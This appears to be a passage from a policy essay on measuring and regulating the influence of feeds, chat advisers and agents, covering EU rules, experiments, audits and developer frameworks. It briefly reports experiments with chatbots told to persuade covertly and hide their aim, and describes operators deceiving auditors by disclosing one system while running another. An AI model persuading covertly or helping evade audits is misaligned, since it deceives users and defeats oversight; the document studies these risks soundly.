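Mendler-Dünner and colleagues designed the study with an antitrust case in mind. In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own price comparison service in search results. The researchers roughly estimate how much of a rival site's traffic Google could redirect through this kind of ranking. They suppose that 80 percent of the site's visitors arrive through Google, and that 70 percent of those arrive while the site is one of the top two results. They reduce the 66 percent loss by a fifth to allow for a smaller effect in second place. Google could then redirect 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66, or about 30 percent, of the site's traffic. The estimate multiplies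 reach by effect, so it would be small if either were small.

The researchers contacted the 85 participants personally or by email, so the exact percentages may not hold for all Google users. They also tested only mild changes with the extension. An experiment on Bing in the Commission's investigation had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results.

To protect privacy, the extension recorded the position of each click but not the search terms or the sites people visited. The study shows that researchers can measure power over traffic without collecting anyone's searches. But click positions alone can't show whether position matters more for medical questions than for recipes, or whether the page people ended up on changed what they learned.

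### Compared with what?

The search experiment compares two arrangements of a page, which is the right way to find out what Google can do by rearranging it. Tappin argues in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* that measuring how chatbots affect society requires a different baseline, what people would have been doing otherwise.

Suppose 100 people ask a chat adviser about an ageing laptop, and 60 of them buy a new battery. If 30 would have bought one without any advice, the adviser's influence is 30 percentage points. If 55 would have bought one after searching the web, its influence compared with a search is 5 points. Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to the adviser's actual effect if most of these people would otherwise have searched.

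*Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports an experiment in which people in the UK researched political issues with either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups learned the same amount. A chatbot can therefore teach people a good deal, even if they would have learned just as much from a search engine.

Whether a chatbot seems to help can depend on the baseline. Tappin describes an experiment in which people spent 15 minutes talking to GPT-3, talking to an anonymous stranger online, watching YouTube or sitting with their thoughts. Talking to GPT-3 reduced loneliness by roughly as much as talking to a stranger, while the other two activities did not reduce it. The chatbot therefore helped compared with YouTube but made no difference compared with a stranger. The study didn't include a group who spent the time with a friend,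 and a chatbot might look harmful compared with that.

The European Union's AI Act has the same gap. It prohibits certain manipulative AI systems that lead people to make a decision they "would not have otherwise taken", if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. As far as Tappin can tell, neither the Act nor its guidelines specify what "otherwise" refers to. It could mean having no AI, having a different version of the same AI, or getting information elsewhere.

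To find out what chatbots replace, researchers can ask people to keep diaries, track what they do online, or pay a random group to stop using chatbots for a while. Diaries depend on memory, and online tracking misses the offline conversations that people would otherwise have had. The answer may also change as more people use chatbots because, as Tappin points out, the friend someone would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot too.

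An experiment can include more than one baseline. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes a trial that assigned half its participants to discuss a conspiracy theory with Google's Gemini, a quarter to read fixed information, and a quarter to chat with Gemini about an unrelated topic. Comparing the first group with those who chatted about an unrelated topic measures the whole effect of the conversation, while comparing it with those who read shows what the conversation adds beyond reading.

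A measure of distance does not distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence, as Hardt and colleagues accept. They describe performative power as a way to flag situations that deserve investigation, and say that a regulator needs further arguments to show that the power causes harm. For a chat adviser, those arguments would have to cover at least whether its claims were true and whether the people it influenced ended up better off.

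### Five ways to gather evidence

Researchers and companies have several other methods, and each one measures something different.

| Method | What it identifies | What data it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout group | The effect of a feature on whatever the operator records | Random assignment by the operator, and records for users with and without the feature | People without the feature are still affected by those who have it |
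| Long field experiment | The effect of weeks or months of use on beliefs, feelings or behaviour | Volunteers, repeated surveys and a comparison group | People drop out, or act differently because they know about the study |
| Audit of conversation logs | How often certain kinds of conversation happen | Private conversations and a reliable way to classify them | There is no comparison group, and most effects occur outside the chat |
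| Rate of following advice | How often people do what the system recommends | Records of both the advice and the action | Some people would have done the same thing anyway |
| Follow-up after exposure ends | How much of an effect remains | Later contact with people from both groups | A single follow-up can't show how the effect will continue to fade |

**Holdout groups.** A company creates a holdout group by keeping a random share of users, perhaps one in a hundred, off a new feature for months. Outsiders can only imitate this. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, used a browser extension to remove the AI-written summaries that Google places on many results pages. They said in Mobile Dev Memo's *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks* that the best method would have been to work with Google on an experiment with millions of users. They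 supposed Google had already run one internally.

Their own two-week experiment had 1,065 participants. Summaries came up in about 42 percent of searches. In those searches, people clicked on ordinary results an average of 0.38 times if they saw the summary and 0.61 times if the extension removed it. Across all searches, that is roughly ten fewer clicks per 100 searches. The two groups clicked about equally often when Google had no summary to show, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. People without summaries were just as satisfied with their searches. But click counts don't measure what people believed afterwards, and a holdout group has the same limitation if the company records only clicks.

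An operator could also show auditors one system and run another. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (2025) models an institution that discloses one algorithm and uses another, while people respond to the disclosed one. This kind of deception is harder with a browser extension, because the extension works on whatever page the company actually sends.

**Long field experiments** can capture beliefs and feelings that no operator records. However, *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that controlled studies of chatbots typically last only weeks, and that people may talk differently to a chatbot if they know researchers will read the conversation. One of the larger trials, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), had 981 participants and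 over 300,000 messages but lasted four weeks.

Dropouts can bias the comparison. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group to Google's conversational "AI Mode" for every search. Many of them left the study, and others installed software to get around the restriction. Those who remained probably liked AI Mode more than the average person, so Agarwal and Sen treat the results for this group as exploratory.

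Audits of conversation logs, such as Sharma and colleagues' study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, cover what people really talk about, at a scale no experiment can match. But examining conversations one at a time can miss gradual changes. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions depressive thoughts ten times, which may be curiosity if it happens in a single conversation but a sign of serious trouble if it is spread over ten weekly ones.

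An auditor has to link a person's conversations over months to see the difference, which is much more intrusive than reading one of them. Users may also have revealed more than they agreed to share with researchers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend technical protections such as adding random noise to the data before analysis, and some projects let people donate anonymised chats. Donors may not be typical users, though, and people who are ashamed of their conversations are unlikely to donate them.

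Rates of following advice overstate influence, because some people would have done the same thing anyway. A company could measure how much its recommendation matters by randomly varying it when two options are about equally good. Suppose it recommends laptop A to a random half of its users and laptop B to the other half. If 65 percent of the first group buy A, compared with 40 percent of the second, then recommending A instead of B raised A's share of purchases by 25 percentage points. It would be wrong to do this with medical advice unless doctors had no reason to prefer one of the options.

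A single follow-up can't show whether a change in opinion will last. Suppose a conversation moves opinion by 10 points and 4 points remain a month later. The effect could keep shrinking by the same proportion every month, leaving almost nothing after six months (10 × 0.4⁶ is about 0.04 points), or it could have settled at 4 points for good. A second follow-up would help distinguish these possibilities. Neither follow-up would detect a lasting effect that works through something other than opinion, such as a new set of accounts in a person's feed or a job they have already left.

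Whichever method researchers use, they also have to choose which outcome to measure. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues found that opinions and actions can change separately. A company that wanted its chatbot to look harmless could therefore measure whichever one changed less.

### An influence profile

No single number covers all of this, but a short profile could be reported alongside a system's autonomy level. The illustrative profile below has six entries for each of three systems. The first four are components of aggregate influence: reach, effect, persistence and whether the changes point in a common direction. The other two are the share of advice that people follow and how easily the result can be reversed. "No estimate" means none of the studies described so far provides a figure, although the operator may have one.

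| | Feed: X's algorithm and US political opinions | Chat adviser: political opinions | Coding agent: the software its users build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy level | About Level 2 for the AI's role | Level 2 for the AI's role | Level 4 for the user's role |
| Reach | About 54 million US adults use X; no estimate of how many use the algorithmic feed | Up to 13% of eligible UK voters in the 2024 election | No estimate |
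| Effect | 0.12 standard deviations after switching it on for seven weeks; close to zero after switching it off | 0.034 standard deviations after eight weeks of covert argument; 0.36 after one open conversation | No estimate |
| Persistence | No estimate for opinions | 36 to 42% of the change after a month | No estimate, but code remains until someone replaces it |
| Common direction | Conservative, on average | No estimate for ordinary use | No estimate |
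| Share of advice followed | No estimate | No estimate for political advice | No estimate |
| Ease of reversal | Users can switch feeds, but may keep the accounts they followed | People can change their minds, but not a vote they have cast | Easy for code with saved earlier versions; hard for deleted data |

The evidence on the feed's effects comes from Gauthier and colleagues. The evidence on the chat adviser's effects comes from Kalla, and the evidence on how long those effects last comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. A survey in the study of political knowledge found that as many as 13 percent of people may have used a chatbot for information relevant to their vote. The entries on reversal are judgments based on how the systems work.

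It would be a mistake to multiply the numbers in a column, because they come from different groups. Kalla's participants used a chatbot built to argue with them, which most of the British voters presumably did not. Each column also covers only one subject, so the same chat adviser would need another profile for relationships, where people may follow its advice more often and find the results harder to undo.

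The coding agent has the highest autonomy level and could still have considerable influence even though its column is the emptiest. Programmers working alone might choose a particular login package for four projects in ten, while the agent chooses it for nine in ten. The agent would then have shifted half of all projects to the same software, and a flaw in that software would affect more than twice as many projects. A company could check for this shift by giving the agent to a random half of its programmers and comparing what the two halves build. The agent's autonomy level would not reveal the shift, because an agent that varied its choices would have the same level.

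The most useful missing entries are probably persistence for the feed and common direction for the chat adviser.

Operators could improve some measures of a system's influence without reducing that influence. If a chat adviser recommends one laptop, it is easy to measure how often customers follow its advice. If the company makes it list three laptops instead, with the company's favourite at the top, there is no longer a single recommendation to track, but most customers may still buy the first one.

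## What oversight based on influence would require

A regulator could choose which AI systems to examine based on what they are allowed to do unsupervised, or on how many people they affect and how strongly. An agent that can move money for 200 business customers would qualify under a rule about unsupervised action as soon as it was released. A rule about influence would cover a feed with 50 million users, even though the feed only sorts posts.

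Unlike a system's autonomy level, its reach and its effect on users can be observed only once it is in use, and both can grow while the software stays the same. Reach is much easier to measure, because a company can count users from its own records but may need months of experiments to learn how the system changes them. A workable rule would therefore select systems by reach and then require their operators to measure the effect.

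### Why an approval step does little against influence

The usual safeguard on an agent is an approval step. Before the shopping agent pays, it shows the woman the laptop and waits. She compares the proposed purchase with what she knows and wants, so if the agent has misread her budget, she will probably notice. The comparison fails if the system has already changed what she knows or wants.

Suppose 10 of every 100 laptops an agent proposes are poor choices. A buyer who has read independent reviews might catch eight of them. A buyer who has read only the agent's own comparison, which makes those 10 laptops look good, might catch one. Both buyers have the same formal right to refuse, but the agent has more real authority over the second.

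Changes in what a person wants are even harder to detect. After a year of watching gadget videos, the woman wants a new laptop every spring, so she approves the purchase, and she is right to, given what she now wants. Asking her to confirm it five times would not reveal the change, because she would say yes each time.

Approvers also see one case at a time. If a chat adviser steers one in 100 of its 50 million users towards the same brand, each user sees a single reasonable recommendation. Only someone who can compare users will find the 500,000 purchases.

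Approval works better if the approver has information that the system didn't supply. A company could give the final say on large purchases to a manager who hasn't read the agent's briefing, or wait a day before approving them. Such measures take time, so they suit a few important decisions better than millions of small ones. Approval is still a good safeguard against many harmful actions, such as deleting a customer database, because the agent is unlikely to have persuaded the company to want them.

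### The European rule based on reach

The European Union already uses reach to decide which online services face extra duties. Under its *Digital Services Act*, adopted in 2022, the European Commission designates online platforms and search engines as "very large" if they average at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10 percent of its population. The extra duties apply regardless of the software's autonomy level and begin four months after the Commission notifies the company.

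The company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service at least once a year, and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact. These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health, children and mental well-being. The company must consider how its recommender system affects each risk and take reasonable measures in response, which may include testing and changing the algorithm. But the Act doesn't require a particular comparison group or unit of measurement, so a company could describe its effect on public debate without estimating how large that effect is.

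The company must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. A chronological feed is one way to comply. The experiments on feeds give little reason to expect much benefit from this option. On X, switching to a chronological feed barely changed users' opinions, and on Facebook it increased content from untrustworthy sources. The option also has no effect on people who never select it.

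Access for researchers may prove more useful. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for "vetted" status if they belong to a research organisation, have no commercial interest in the results, disclose their funding, can protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge. The regulator can then require the company to share data with them for research on systemic risks. The company has 15 days to request changes if it lacks the data or if sharing them would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

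This right covers data but does not explicitly allow researchers to order an experiment. They could request records of a platform's existing holdout group, but might be unable to make the platform create one. Early use has been slow in Germany, where six of the eight applications the regulator had received by the end of 2025 were withdrawn, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

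The 45 million threshold is easy to apply but measures only reach. Someone who asks for one recipe a month counts as much as someone who talks to a chatbot for two hours every night. Companies also report their own user figures. Because the Commission designates individual services, a company that spreads its users over several smaller apps could escape designation. A vendor that supplies one model to hundreds of shops could escape it too.

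### ChatGPT as a search engine

On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, making it the first AI chatbot on the Commission's list (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold for designation. The Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* classifies ChatGPT as a search engine because it can answer questions by searching the web. The extra duties that come with designation apply from the turn of the year, so in early December 2026 OpenAI has only the general duties of a search engine.

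It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the 159.1 million are users of its search function, and that most people use ChatGPT through the chat, which doesn't always search. The Commission's decision does not appear to separate the two. Earlier designations suggest a narrow reading, since Snapchat's covered its social network but not its messaging. However, companies must also assess "related systems", and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat could count as one.

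On the narrow reading, OpenAI would have to assess how ChatGPT finds and cites a web page about laptop batteries, but perhaps not how it answers someone who asks whether to leave her partner. Influence on political opinions might receive more scrutiny than influence on personal decisions, although people may be more likely to act on personal advice.

The *Digital Services Act* prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise seriously impair their ability to decide freely. The article containing this ban covers online platforms and doesn't mention search engines, so by its wording the ban doesn't apply to ChatGPT as long as ChatGPT counts only as a search engine.

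Chatbots below the threshold have none of the extra duties unless they are part of a larger service that has them. The Commission used this route in January 2026, when it opened an investigation into Grok, which is part of X, and into X's recommender systems.

Enforcement so far has mostly concerned matters other than preference-shaping. PPC Land lists fines of €120 million for X, partly over its public record of advertisements; €200 million for Temu, for failing to assess the risks of illegal products; and €550 million for AliExpress. The nearest case to preference-shaping concerns addictive design on Instagram and Facebook. In July 2026, the Commission issued preliminary findings in that case, which are accusations the company can still answer.

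Cases also take a long time. The Commission fined Temu two years after designating it. At the same pace, a first fine for ChatGPT would come in August 2028, when people may be using a very different product.

### The European ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act, by contrast, has a rule that depends on how a system influences people and applies even to systems with very few users. *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that this ban on manipulation makes a system illegal only if it meets several conditions together. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These techniques must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision and leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The distortion must also cause significant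 harm or be reasonably likely to.

Kalla's covertly persuasive chatbot shows how narrow the ban is. It hid its purpose, which might well count as a deceptive technique, but a regulator would struggle to show that a one-percentage-point shift on an economic policy distorted anyone's behaviour or caused significant harm. Burying a repair kit on page nine of a shop's results raises a similar problem, because each shopper loses little. The ban also covers distortion of a group's behaviour, according to the text quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, so a regulator might argue that small losses to millions of people add up, though the wording leaves this uncertain.

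The ban targets the worst techniques and does not limit a system's total influence. An adviser that answers honestly but leans towards one side would therefore almost certainly be legal, however many people it influenced.

The manipulation ban has applied to chatbots in the EU since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect only on August 2, 2026. In May 2026, countries were still choosing the authorities that would enforce it, according to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026). Most of the member states at a consultation saw no need to change the list of banned practices, partly because they had so little experience with it. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. By early December,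 regulators had been able to enforce the manipulation ban for four months, less than a quarter of the time the Temu case took from opening to fine.

The AI Act also uses influence to define one high-risk category: systems intended to affect an election's outcome or how people vote. A general chat adviser can probably stay out of that category if its provider rules out such uses, even if many users ask it about candidates. The Act gives reach a smaller role, requiring the Commission to take into account how widely people are likely to use a system when it considers adding a new high-risk use.

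### How AI developers treat manipulation

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. The developers disagree about whether to include manipulation.

Google DeepMind added a manipulation threshold in September 2025, in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and this could reasonably be expected to cause harm on a severe scale. Because the threshold is based on what a model could do, a weaker model that slightly shifts the beliefs or behaviour of a hundred million people might never reach it.

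OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The original 2023 version had tracked it alongside risks such as cyberattacks. OpenAI said the framework was for a specific kind of severe harm and that persuasion didn't meet the criteria. It said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political manipulation and investigations of covert influence campaigns. It also argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions.

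The 2025 criteria help explain the decision. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and a tracked risk also had to be sudden or impossible to remedy. These criteria are sensible for a plan against catastrophes, but they exclude most aggregate influence because it builds up slowly and no single conversation does much damage.

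Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 also set no threshold for persuasion, because the company thought the capability was not yet well enough understood. Anthropic addresses manipulation mainly through training. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, instructs the model not to manipulate people and to take extra care because of its reach. Anthropic's reasoning is that Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This is close to the argument for measuring aggregate influence, but an instruction to a model doesn't show whether the model follows it.

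The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, brings some of these companies' approaches closer together. Its safety chapter lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that providers of the most capable models should always assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. It describes this risk as including manipulation of large populations, so the number of people affected matters. The code is voluntary, but Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all signed it. By signing, OpenAI agreed to assess for European regulators a risk that it had dropped from its own framework three months earlier.

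### Warnings before a conversation

Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to a chatbot. Four experiments, reported in three papers from 2026, suggest that people need to know more than that to resist persuasion.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* describes an experiment in which three groups, totaling 1,500 UK adults, talked to the same chatbot as it argued for one of 60 policies. The first group received no notice. The second saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. The third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim.

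*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* found that the conversation moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice, 13.1 points with the label, and 6.3 points with both the label and the instructions. The label probably failed to reduce the shift because people already knew they were talking to an AI. At least 98 percent of people in every group knew this afterward, and almost 30 percent of those who saw no label remembered one. People who read the instructions argued back more, whereas participants in Tomaino's studies tended not to argue back with an AI.

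A general warning can reduce a chatbot's influence without revealing what that particular chatbot is trying to do. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some participants that developers and others can prompt AI models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, in which the chatbot usually argued against each person's existing view, warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48 percent (confidence interval 37 to 60 percent). In the second experiment, also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable difference.

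| What people learned beforehand | Participants | What the chatbot argued for | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| They were talking to an AI | 1,500 UK adults, in three groups | One side of a policy issue | No detectable change |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | The same experiment | One side of a policy issue | Fell by half |
| AI models can be prompted to persuade | 3,208 Americans, in two experiments | Usually the opposite of the person's view | Fell by 48% |
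| ChatGPT is biased against their party | 2,144 Americans, in four groups | The consensus among economists | Fell by 28% |

The last row shows a danger of warnings. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) instructed ChatGPT to truthfully persuade people who held a common misconception about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party and saw a photo of OpenAI's chief executive with one of that party's politicians.

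Agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who saw no warning and by 0.86 points among those who read this one, a 28 percent smaller drop. Without the warning, 34 percent of people gave up the misconception completely, compared with 22 percent of those who read it. A politician who dislikes a chatbot's accurate answers could reduce their influence in the same way by calling the chatbot biased.

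A good warning would make people resist bad arguments more than good ones. None of these experiments compared accurate and misleading chatbots under the same warning, which would test for this. Orchinik and Rand found no significant loss of trust in AI generally, which is encouraging, but people can trust AI as much as before and still reject a correct answer.

The effect may also wear off, because a user who sees the same notice every day may stop reading it. Participants saw each warning once, just before a conversation they knew was part of a study. In the shopping experiment described earlier, readers were still much more likely to choose sponsored books even with a "Sponsored" label and a warning. And a disclosure of intent works only if the company tells the truth, which is why *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* recommends making such disclosures binding and open to audit.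 An ordinary chat adviser may have no persuasive instructions to disclose, even if its training has made it agree with people too readily.

### Standing experiments and public reports

Regulators could require very large services to maintain permanent holdout groups and survey the people in them. A platform with 45 million users that kept 1 percent of them on a plain version would have a holdout group of 450,000. Detecting an effect as small as the 0.034 standard deviations in Kalla's experiment would take roughly 13,600 answers from each group, assuming an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect and the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm. Only about 3 percent of the holdout group would need to answer.

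That 3 percent might not resemble everyone else. If a feed makes people angrier, and angry people are more willing to answer surveys about politics, the comparison will be biased even though the platform assigned the feeds at random. A chat adviser also has no obvious plain version to compare it with. Giving some users an older model would measure the effect of the update, not of the chatbot, and could leave those users with worse medical advice.

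Privacy is a more general objection. A platform that surveys its users' political views would hold a sensitive record of those views, which it could use for the targeting the survey was meant to reveal. An outside body could run the survey and return only group averages, but someone would still have to link the answers to users' feeds.

Companies could publish the results as influence reports, with one influence profile, as described earlier, for each important subject. A regulator or independent panel would have to choose the subjects and outcomes in advance, since a company could otherwise report only on those it barely affects. The reports might also help manipulators, for example by showing which ranking changes sway undecided voters the most, so the public version might give the total effect and leave out the method.

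The cost would be small for the largest platforms but could be serious for a new competitor, which is a reason to keep a threshold, even a crude one. Free expression is a harder objection, because the law seldom makes newspapers run experiments on their readers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court treated a platform's selection of posts under its own content rules as expression, but left open the status of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A duty to measure would interfere with expression less than a duty to change the ranking, but would still burden it.

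In *Amazon EU Sàrl v Commission* (2025), Amazon argued that its designation as a very large platform violated its freedom to conduct a business, its freedom of expression, and its rights to property, privacy and equal treatment. The EU's General Court dismissed the case, but a legislator who wanted to add a duty to run experiments would still have to show that the extra burden was justified.

### Outside audits

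The *Digital Services Act* already requires very large services to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditors must not have sold the company other related services in the previous 12 months, and they may not audit it for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. They give a positive, qualified or negative opinion. If the opinion is not positive, the company has a month to set out what it will do in response.

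These auditors check whether the company has obeyed the law. A feed could receive a positive opinion and still have a large influence, provided the company had assessed its risks and taken reasonable measures. To audit influence, someone would have to repeat the company's experiments or run new ones, and check that the version tested was the one users received.

Browser extensions already allow some of this for feeds without the company's help. Chat advisers are harder to study because the evidence is in private conversations. Auditors could send prepared questions to a chatbot thousands of times, from accounts with different histories, and look for answers that lean one way. This would reveal a lean without exposing anyone's conversations, but finding out whether the lean changed anyone's mind would require volunteers.

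### Limits on training for engagement or approval

A regulator could also restrict the incentive to change people, for example by banning companies from training feeds for long-term engagement or chatbots on users' ratings. Such a rule would go further than the others because it would change products for all users before anyone had shown that a particular product did harm.

Restricting what a system optimises might fail. A feed that optimises only the next click can still change users' tastes by accident, and may show more clickbait than one that optimises over a longer period. Users' ratings reward flattery, but they also help a company find answers that are confusing or useless, so banning all learning from approval would remove useful information along with the harmful incentive.

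Critics could also call such oversight paternalistic. The woman may know exactly what gadget videos do to her and enjoy them anyway. A rule that made her feed duller for her own good would replace her view of her interests with a regulator's. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, users of the alternative feeds had slightly worse experiences, although the feeds reduced polarization a little.

A more modest rule would require companies to test for shifts in taste before release, tell users what the software optimises and let them choose something else. Online platforms in the EU must already state their main ranking criteria in their terms and conditions. A short notice in the feed would reach more people. It would also bring the feed closer to the standard that a change in preferences is acceptable if the person knew about it, agreed and could stop.

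### Who would watch the regulator

Each of these proposals gives somebody more power over influential systems. Regulators who could dictate how a feed ranks posts would gain much of the platform's performative power, and might use it to help the government that appointed them. Demoting a subject in the name of healthy public debate could be enough to keep it off the agenda without censorship, as US Steel's reputation kept air pollution off the agenda in Gary.

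The *Digital Services Act* shows both the danger and some ways to limit it. In a crisis that seriously threatens public security or health, the Commission can require very large services to reduce their contribution to the threat. The Commission needs a recommendation from a board of national regulators and must publish its decision. The measures can last up to three months, with a possible extension of up to three more. The company chooses the specific measures, but the Commission can ask it to reconsider them if they don't work, and a company that faces large fines in other cases may not feel free to refuse.

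Oversight would be safer if one body could order measurements, another could order changes, and courts could review both. Independent researchers with access to the same data could check whether a platform's influence had shifted after a regulator intervened. A body that can only order measurements has less power to abuse, though it could still investigate only the platforms its government dislikes.
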